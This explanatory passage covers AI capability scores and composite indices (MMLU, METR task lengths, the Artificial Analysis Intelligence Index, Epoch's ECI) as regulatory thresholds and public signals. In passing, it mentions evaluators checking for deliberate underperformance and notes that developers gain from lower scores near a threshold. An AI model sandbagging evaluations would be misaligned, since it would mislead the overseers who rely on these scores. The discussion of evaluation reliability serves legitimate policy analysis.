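# AI capability indices and leaderboards as policy thresholds and public signals of risk

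## What capability scores are and why rules need thresholds

A capability score is a number for how well an AI model performs on some measure. Companies, officials, journalists and investors use these scores to decide which models deserve attention or worry. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers agree on limits based on how well a model predicts text and on other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that text prediction is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out the later training in which a model learns to write code and solve problems.

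### From one question to a score

Most capability scores start with a test much like a school exam. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test from 2020 on history, law, genetics and many other subjects. Here is an invented question in its style: "A ball thrown straight up reaches its highest point. What is its acceleration there? (A) zero; (B) 9.8 m/s² upward; (C) 9.8 m/s² downward; (D) it depends on the mass." A program compares the model's letter with the answer key, gives one point for C and none for any other letter, and reports the share of questions the model got right. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks and the rule for scoring them.

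Even a plain percentage needs some interpretation. On a test with four options per question, random guessing earns 25%. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. By this formula, it could answer about a quarter of the questions without guessing. Around 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so even a model that answers every valid question correctly cannot score much above 93%.

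Other benchmarks use longer tasks. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, gives the models programming tasks and pays human programmers to do the same tasks while being timed. One task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies without breaking any of its functions, which takes a person about eight hours. METR's headline result is roughly how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds in half its attempts.

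Benchmarks wear out. GPT-4 reached 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, close enough together that the order among them could be chance. Researchers call this saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on it. They take the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and divide the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce:

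*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[ *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m* ]

Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the top five models, divided by the noise in that gap. The index equals 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. To calculate the noise, they set *m* to the square root of the number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate. On a test of 10,000 questions, *m* is 100, and the index is about 0.78 if the top five scores range from 90% to 92% and about 0.07 if they range from 70% to 80%.

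Of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, the range they label high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on their formula using the square root of the number of questions. With the full 10,000 questions in the formula, the same gap between 92% and 90% is nearly five standard errors wide, and the benchmark does not look saturated. When they tested the effect of this choice, the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five bands. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

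A score also depends on how hard the tester tries. Getting a model's best performance, called elicitation, involves choosing the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use and the computing time it gets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that testers prompt all models in the same way, repeat runs with varied wording, and check whether a low score reflects inability, a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance. Small differences in set-up can change the result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own runs of 14 benchmarks with those of HELM, a public evaluation project, and dropped four because the models tested in both places ranked in a different order. With only three such models to compare, this is thin evidence of how common the problem is.

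Because any single benchmark is narrow and loses its usefulness over time, several organisations combine many benchmarks into a composite index. The simplest method is a weighted average, for which the organisation must choose the weights. A model that scores 80% on a knowledge test and 40% on a programming test gets 60 if the two count equally, but 50 if programming counts three times as much. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks. It uses the results of models that were tested on more than one benchmark to work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other, and gives higher scores to models that do well on the hard ones. Epoch can therefore compare models from different years even when they share few tests.

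A leaderboard publicly ranks models by benchmark score, index score or user votes. Readers who see only the order cannot tell whether first and second place differ by a tenth of a point or by ten points.

### How a model gets its abilities

In pretraining, the first of two stages in training a large language model, the model reads an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts text held back from training, so a lower loss is better. If the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss is the average of −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so people also call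 pretraining loss "log-perplexity". A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely candidates.

The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards good outputs, such as code that passes its tests. Kaplan explains that in this stage models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure any of this learning.

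GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and are clearly different in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's published curve as showing little difference in their pretraining, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. The exact difference is uncertain because a change in how the models cut text into tokens may distort the early part of the curve.

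Both stages use computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The order in which measures become available matters a good deal to anyone writing rules. A developer can calculate training compute before buying any chips, but can measure loss only once training is under way. Benchmark results come later still because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a developer may learn little from testing an early-stage model until further training has prepared it to answer.

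### Why a rule needs a threshold

Safety duties cost money. The more thorough assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes include trials in which novices simulate the key steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, to measure how much the model helps. Even preparing a test can be expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that getting a human reference time for one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. It would also require a programmer who is free for about a month.

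No government could demand expensive testing of every student who adapts a free model on a rented chip. A law that required testing only for "dangerous" models would be circular, because a developer would have to run the expensive test to find out whether the law required it. A threshold avoids this problem by setting a value of some cheaper measure above which a duty, a limit or extra scrutiny applies. Ideally, the developer knows before training starts which side of the threshold the model will fall on. This is the main attraction of compute thresholds, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act.

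Voluntary limits also need thresholds. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Without a measure that outsiders can check, each company would decide for itself whether it had kept to such a limit.

Any inexpensive measure will put some harmless models above the line and some dangerous ones below it. How much these errors matter depends on what happens when a model crosses the line. If experts only take a closer look, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary assessment, so the legislator can set the line low. The measure has to be far more accurate if training must stop, because a company may lose a year of work to a false alarm. Developers already use inexpensive scores to decide which models need a closer look. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a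 model that does clearly worse on the relevant benchmarks than an earlier model already judged safe usually needs no further testing, while a model closer to the frontier gets slower and more realistic tests.

### Four routes from a score to a decision

A law can impose requirements on every developer whose model exceeds a given score on a named index. Courts can enforce such a rule, but it becomes outdated when the test does. If a legislature had set the threshold at 85% on MMLU in 2023, GPT-4 would have exceeded it. By 2026 AI companies had largely stopped reporting MMLU scores, so the regulator would have had to run an obsolete test to apply the law.

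Companies can write scores into their own policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have published safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. These frameworks mostly describe the thresholds in words, such as the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use biological or chemical weapons. Scores then serve as evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic tracked the pace of progress with a version of the ECI when it evaluated its model Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A company can revise its policy much faster than a parliament can amend a statute, which helps when a benchmark is no longer useful but also makes it easier for the company to change a threshold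 it finds inconvenient.

Officials can rely on a score that no law or rule names. If a ministry reviews every foreign model that tops a certain index, the index is a de facto trigger, even though developers could not have learned of it from any law. Outsiders have trouble seeing this kind of use, and officials can easily get it wrong. For example, an Indian official may want to know how far the country's models trail the leaders. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) shows why this is difficult. Indian models post their strongest results on MMLU and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report neither. The likely reason is saturation, but a company may also drop a test to save money or to look better, and the official cannot tell which from the missing score.

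Lastly, capability scores shape what the public and the markets expect. Lee thinks METR's chart of task lengths has done a lot to create the impression that AI progress is accelerating, especially since METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in early 2026, twice the figure for the previous leader. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Company leaders watch the rankings too. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, quotes Altman as wanting OpenAI "at the top of things like LM arena", a leaderboard that ranks models by user votes. None of this creates a duty, but it affects where money goes and how urgent a law seems.

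### Reliability, danger and rules

Three questions about these scores are easy to run together, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

Capability scores can have wide margins of error. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 on the ECI, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was over a threshold of 155. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model had begun to solve the hardest tasks METR had. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

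A capability score may be repeatable and still not measure danger. General benchmarks stand in for tests of dangerous abilities because models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, but this tendency can fail for the dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes a model that ranks below the leaders on general tests but gains a new way of taking in or producing information that makes it useful in biological laboratory work. Its index score would barely change. The ability to handle longer documents, by contrast, may be very useful to customers but change the risk very little.

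A score used in a rule has to remain reliable even when people have a reason to change it. Companies currently benefit from high scores, so most testing precautions aim to catch inflated ones. But if a score above some threshold triggers a burdensome duty, a company just above it benefits from scoring lower, and may only need to put less effort into the test. Epoch AI also describes the ECI as its own independent product, over which it has full rights. If a law named the index, a private group could therefore change the law's scope by adding benchmarks or revising the method.

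## Indices built as weighted averages: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models and publishes the results. Its Intelligence Index (the AA Index) is a weighted average of benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 100. VentureBeat says developers and corporate buyers watch the company's rankings closely. Between January and November 2026 the company replaced or revised every test in the index, so a model that scored 50 in the spring may differ greatly in ability from one that scored 50 in the autumn.

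### How version 5.0.1 produces a score

Version 5.0.1 dates from November 2026 and combines nine evaluations in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total. Artificial Analysis lists the weights and grading rules on its methodology page:

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 office tasks from long business projects | Panels of AI judges |
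| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 workflows across business apps | Program |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 questions on long documents | One AI judge |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 changes to open-source software | Program and one AI judge |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 command-line tasks | Program |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 research tasks | Program |
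| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 physics problems | Program |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 factual questions | One AI judge |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 expert-level questions | One AI judge |

If a model scores 30% on FrontierCode and 50% on Terminal-Bench, its Coding category score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38, because FrontierCode makes up 15 of the category's 25 points, or 60%. Coding then adds 38/4 = 9.5 points to the total.

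Five of the nine tests, worth 60% of the total, require the model to act as an agent, working through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line instead of answering a question once. These tasks are expensive to write, so there are few of them and each counts for a lot. One CritPt problem is worth 0.25 points of the AA Index, about 75 times as much as a correct answer on AA-Omniscience adds through accuracy.

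A model's score depends on the scoring rules as well as the tasks. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective the model completes, but no credit if the model breaks something it had to leave alone. In September, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 68.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under this rule, although the model had fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows. GDP.pdf is stricter and gives an answer credit only if it meets every criterion, with about 13 criteria per question. If a model met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would score only about 34%.

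AA-Omniscience contributes accuracy, weighted at 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either gets wrong or declines. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 30/50, or 60%, and AA-Omniscience adds 0.10 × 50 + 0.05 × 40 = 7 points to its total. A model that declined every question would get 5 points.

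AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is not a percentage. AI judges compare the files that two models produced for the same task, and a statistical model turns the wins and losses, together with results on pass/fail checks, into an Elo rating of the kind chess players have. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, to 1,000. It then converts each rating to a number between 0 and 1:

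clamp((Elo − 500)/2000)

"Clamp" means that values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, a rating of 1,700 becomes 0.60, and a rating of 2,500 or more becomes 1. At a weight of 15%, an extra 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the AA Index. If the company had chosen a range of 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same 100 rating points would have added 1.5 points. The range therefore acts as a second weight that a reader of the table would not notice.

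In their standard 2008 handbook on composite indicators, the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre warn that different methods of normalisation, or putting scores on a common scale, can give different results. One common method sets the worst performer to 0 and the best to 1, so scores can shift whenever a new model takes the lead. Artificial Analysis avoids this by using a fixed range and freezing each model's rating when the model enters the index, though it may still change the range as models improve.

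AI models do much of the grading. Programs alone grade four tests, which carry 40% of the weight. For AA-Briefcase, the company draws each judge from a panel of three models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce a judge's possible bias towards models from its own family. A single OpenAI model judges each of the other four tests, worth 45% of the index, though automatic tests do part of the grading on FrontierCode. OpenAI's models rank near the top of the index. The risk of bias is small where the judge only checks an answer against a known solution, as in HLE-Diamond, and greater where it assesses code quality.

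A change in August gives some idea of how much the judges affect scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three older judges with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and updated one benchmark at the same time. Most models moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Shifts of this size matter little to anyone who wants a rough picture of the field, but a gain as large as Muse Spark's could push a model over a threshold two points away.

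### What the average hides

Mistral Large 4 had an AA Index score of 26.0 in early November. Raschka (2026) calculated its category scores as 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. Their average is 26.05, which can differ slightly from the official total because of rounding and because the official total uses the frozen AA-Briefcase rating. A model that scored 26 in every category would get the same total, as would one with Mistral Large 4's Science and Knowledge Work scores swapped. An official worried about models helping with laboratory research would have good reason to treat these models differently.

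In a weighted average, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, point for point, which the OECD and JRC handbook calls "compensation". A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives a lower result when the scores are uneven. Mistral Large 4 would score 23.7 by this method, while the model with 26 in every area would still score 26.

The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. Take two invented models and the four categories as they stood in June 2026, when the first one was called Agents:

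| | Agents | Coding | Science | General | Equal weights | Weights of 34/24/24/18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Model B | 50 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 47.0 | 47.4 |

Model B leads by a point when the categories count equally, as they did in version 4.0. With the weights of version 4.1, the same scores give Model A a total of 0.34 × 60 + 0.24 × 40 + 0.24 × 40 + 0.18 × 44 = 47.5, which puts it ahead. If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, A leads when Agents counts for more than about 32%.

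The choice between 25% and 34% depends on what one wants a model to do, so no test result can settle it. For this reason, the OECD and the JRC treat weights as value judgements. They advise index makers to recalculate the index with other plausible weights, normalisations and averaging methods, and to publish how much the ranks change. A geometric mean would put B ahead of A under both sets of weights. The two are therefore best treated as too close to rank, but a reader cannot tell this from the scores of 47.5 and 47.4 alone.

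Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indices for six professional fields, weighted by how often each ability comes up in the field's work. AutomationBench-AA counts for 5% of the main index but 35% of the one for strategy and operations. The coding tests make up a quarter of the main index, 15% of the engineering index and none of the other five. A lawyer and a software company could therefore read the same test results and reasonably prefer different models.

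### The versions of 2025 and 2026

The company revised the index three times within a month in 2025. On 5 August it dropped two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and the 2024 edition of the AIME, an American school competition. It added the 2025 AIME and IFBench, which tests instruction following. A day later it added a test of reasoning over long documents. In September, version 3.0 added the first two agent tests, Terminal-Bench Hard and 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, in which the model handles technical support cases.

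Version 4.0 followed in January 2026. Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the AIME and the programming test LiveCodeBench, and added AA-Omniscience, CritPt and GDPval-AA, a test of producing documents, spreadsheets and other professional work. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that leading models had largely mastered the three removed tests. GPT-5.2 scored 96.9% on the AIME but about 11.5% on CritPt. If each test had a 10% weight, replacing the AIME with CritPt would lower the model's total by about 8.5 points.

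The best score fell from 73 to about 50, and the order changed. Gemini 3 Pro had tied for first with GPT-5.2 in version 3.0, three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, according to the website Aigazine. In version 4.0, GPT-5.2 led with 51, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48.

In June, version 4.1 raised the weight of the Agents category from 25% to 34% and cut General to 18%. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench because it was saturated and replaced three agent tests with harder versions. It then delayed further changes to keep the index stable during several large model launches (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The delay ended on 4 September with version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and removed GPQA Diamond, a saturated test of graduate-level science. To make the index harder to game, the company also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers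 to 40%. Later in September, version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA.

Artificial Analysis (2026) called version 5, dated 27 October, its biggest upgrade since January. This version added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, removed three tests, including GDPval-AA, and returned to four equal categories. The private share rose to 60%. Such an upgrade keeps scores down, as the revised CritPt shows. The company left out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved each of them in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71% on the full set but 50% on the revised one.

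Replacing saturated tests keeps the index useful, but good replacements are hard to make. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) argues that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while nobody has a comparable recipe for making meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. Because the tests change, comparing scores from different versions of the index can be misleading.

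### The same models before and after June 2026

When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 of its index on 16 June, it published new scores for models it had already rated under version 4.0. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weights model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private.

| Model | Type | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 61 | 56 | −5 |
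| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Open | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 52 | 44 | −8 |

The company's announcements confirm the older figures. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 61.4, which was 1.2 points above GPT-5.5. The other version 4.0 scores appear in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). DeepSeek's 52 is rounded, and a copy of the ranking in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists it as 51.5.

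Suppose a rule had applied extra scrutiny to every model with a score of 50 or more. It would have covered all six models on 15 June but only Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 a day later, even though the developers of the other four had changed nothing. Lowering the threshold to 45, to match the five-point fall in the two leading scores, would have covered Gemini again but still missed all three open models.

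The gap between open and closed models also grew. In April, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 led the best open models by 6 points. On the new scale, GPT-5.5 led Kimi K2.6 by 12 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 11. Since Chinese companies made all ten of the top open models in April, a reader comparing the two gaps might easily have concluded that China had fallen much further behind in under two months.

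The change probably comes from the new mix of tests. Openness does not explain it, because Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro lost as many points as Kimi K2.6. If every model scores 80 on a test that counts for 10%, the test adds 8 points to every total and does not affect the gaps between models. Replacing it with a harder test lowers all the scores and spreads them out. The open models were already well behind on agent work in April, with 43% to 46% on Terminal-Bench Hard against 61% for GPT-5.5. The wider gap may therefore be more accurate for long tasks, in which case the April figure was too small and the gap itself had not grown.

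The revision also reversed the order of two models. Kimi K2.6 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by two points under version 4.0 and trailed it by one point under version 4.1.

Later versions of the index changed the scores again. MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 54 to 42 in June and to 26 by the end of September. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 50 under version 4.3. The August edition of DeepSeek V4 Pro fell further. Willison (2026) noted on 17 August that a much smaller Qwen model scored 52, one point behind it, which implies a score of 53 for DeepSeek. It scored 36 under version 4.3 and 23 on a later Artificial Analysis page, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析*.

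A new version of the index can also raise a model's score. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 under version 4.3 to 57 under version 5, while the open model GLM-5.3 fell from at least 42 to 32. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between open and closed models had widened from 3 points to 12. That figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, as an open model, although its developer had not yet released the parameters. 杨 (2026) pointed out in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, written for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that the best score among models people could download was 32. That was 26 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. An official who asked how far open models trailed could have been told 12 points or 26 on the same day.

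The company's stated margin of error is tiny compared with these shifts. VentureBeat reported in January that Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeat runs of certain models. Repeat runs show how much a score varies when the same model retakes the same test, but not how much it would change with different tasks. If the tasks in FrontierCode, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench tests are treated as random draws from a larger pool, the small number of tasks alone gives the total a standard error of up to 1.5 points. The error in the gap between two models is probably smaller than two independent errors of that size would imply, because both models face the same tasks. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence that it is the better model.

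Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to deal with the breaks between versions. It tracks models over time on one continuous scale. Raschka instead stores the version and date with every score and never mixes versions in a ranking. This works only for models that Artificial Analysis has retested. Six days after version 5 came out, 87 of the models in Raschka's catalogue had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total score under the new version. A rule that referred to the current version would have had no score to apply to most of them.

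### Who pays for the index, and the case for one number

Artificial Analysis earns money from the industry it measures. In its 2025 year-end report, the company advertises subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter and invites customers to join "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises". It also offers developers help launching a model, including brand assets and "independent validation". Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, has invested in the company, as DeepLearning.AI disclosed in its article on version 4.0. Some of the tests come from businesses with their own stake in AI. For example, Cognition, which wrote FrontierCode, sells an AI coding agent.

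None of this is evidence that anyone has bought a better score. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, judges and many of its prompts, and runs the tests itself under the same conditions for every model. A developer that suspected unfair treatment could repeat the public tests but not the private ones, which now make up most of the index. Private tests are harder to game, but they require outsiders to trust the company more.

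Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but calls it "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". Its usefulness is clearest in price comparisons. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol within one point, each at roughly a third of its cost per task. A buyer with nine separate test scores for each model would have found it much harder to see that these models offered similar performance for less money. Because the buyer is comparing models on a single day, under a single version of the index, it doesn't matter that their scores will be different by the autumn. The buyer can also look up the individual tests before signing a contract.

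## Indices that estimate a hidden ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to measure AI progress over long periods, such as the years since 2023. The AA Index changes its tests too often to do this. The ECI treats each test score as evidence of an ability that can't be observed directly, and estimates that ability from all the scores at once.

### Item response theory

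School examiners had to compare scores from tests of different difficulty long before AI companies did. Suppose Anna scores 90% on an easy mathematics paper and Ben scores 50% on a hard one. The percentages alone do not show who is better. But if pupils who sat both papers averaged 95% on Anna's and 30% on Ben's, Ben is probably stronger. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, applies this reasoning numerically by placing pupils and questions on one scale. A pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on how far their ability is above or below the question's difficulty.

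The ECI applies the same idea to AI models, with a whole benchmark in place of a question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. As ability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and a larger slope makes the curve steeper.

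Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, compared with 0.08 for WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the curve reaches 80% where *a*(*C* − *D*) = ln 4 and 20% where *a*(*C* − *D*) = −ln 4. These points are 2 ln 4/*a* apart, or about 2.77/*a*, which is 13 ECI points for ARC-AGI and 35 for WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability more sharply than WeirdML does, but over a narrower range.

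The formula can also convert a score to an ability. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to about 2 ECI points, while a rise from 89% to 99% corresponds to about 12. A weighted average like the AA Index would count the two gains equally.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used each benchmark's overall score because many developers do not publish results for individual questions. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them separately, that benchmark would count about twice as much, with the same questions and answers. Whoever chooses the benchmarks therefore influences the result, even though the ECI has no table of weights.

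### How Epoch AI fits the scale

Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian method, which starts with very broad assumptions and narrows them to values that could plausibly have produced the observed scores. This gives a range of plausible abilities for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average as the model's ECI, along with a 90% credible interval. The fit uses only benchmark scores, so a model's release date, cost and developer's reputation don't affect its ECI.

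Real scores scatter around the curve, and Epoch AI estimates this scatter separately for each benchmark. It is largest for expected scores near 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Scores near the ends are still less informative, because the curve is so flat there that a small difference in score can mean a large difference in ability. For example, if ARC-AGI scores typically missed the curve by 10 percentage points at its middle, Epoch AI's formulas would estimate a model's ability to within about 1.9 points either way from a single score near 50%, and to within about 4.4 points from one near 95%.

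For this reason, a model qualifies for the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0% or 100%. A very strong model tested only on easy benchmarks gets no ECI, however high its scores are.

The scale needs two fixed points because adding 50 to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions, and neither would doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, to 150, much as the Celsius scale assigns values to the freezing and boiling points of water. These two scores have no credible interval, but only because Epoch AI fixes them and measures every other model relative to them. The zero point is arbitrary, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more able than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Versions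 of the index fitted on other benchmarks, such as Anthropic's internal one, can use the same anchors and still give different scores.

Epoch AI's *Overview* links to the code, so outsiders can repeat the fit or try it with other benchmarks. The ECI avoids the abrupt version changes of the AA Index, but its scores can still change because every new result enters a joint fit of all the models. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 134.9 in Epoch AI's data when the newest models dated from September 2025, and 140.4 in a later dataset that ran to December. At the pace of progress Epoch AI estimated for that period, the difference equals about four months of improvement by the leading models.

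### Linking old and new benchmarks

Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common. Suppose there are three benchmarks, Old, Middle and New, each with a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 80% on Old and 20% on Middle. Model B scores 80% on Middle and 20% on New. Model C has taken only New and scores 50%. A score of 80% puts a model's ability 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 20% puts it 14 points below. Middle's difficulty is therefore 14 points above A's ability, B's ability is 28 points above A's, and New's difficulty is 42 points above A's ability. A score of 50% means that ability equals difficulty, so C's ability is also 42 points above A's, although A and C have taken none of the same benchmarks.

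C's position depends on B's results. If B had scored 30% on New instead of 20%, the method would place New about 5 points lower, and C would fall too, even though its own score had not changed. With dozens of models linking the same benchmarks, one odd result would matter far less.

The links between real benchmarks can be weak. GSM8K contains school-level math word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME contains competition math problems. The five models with scores on both in Epoch AI's published results got 82% to 92% on GSM8K but only 1% to 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. OTIS Mock AIME is clearly much harder, but these scores lie so close to the flat ends of the curves that they give only a rough idea of how much harder. A more precise estimate has to come from scores on other benchmarks.

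New benchmarks have a similar problem. When nearly every model does badly on a hard new test, Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the test's difficulty. The estimate should improve once stronger models reach the steep part of the curve. Until then, the first model to do well on the test may get too high a score on the index.

Sparse data also produce very wide intervals for older models. Epoch AI gave OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model from 2022, an ECI of 50 with an interval from 10 to 119. Gaps in the data can persist because developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rebuilt the index with four abilities per model instead of one. It found that the benchmarks most typical of its "Legacy QA" ability had last been run on models from mid-2024 or earlier. Its data contained only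 6% of the possible scores, and repeated fits reached different solutions until the researchers added assumptions, such as that new models in a family usually improve on their predecessors.

### Tests of the method

Ho and colleagues worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the research. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted the curves by least squares, which finds the single set of values that minimizes the total squared error. Epoch AI later replaced this with the Bayesian method.

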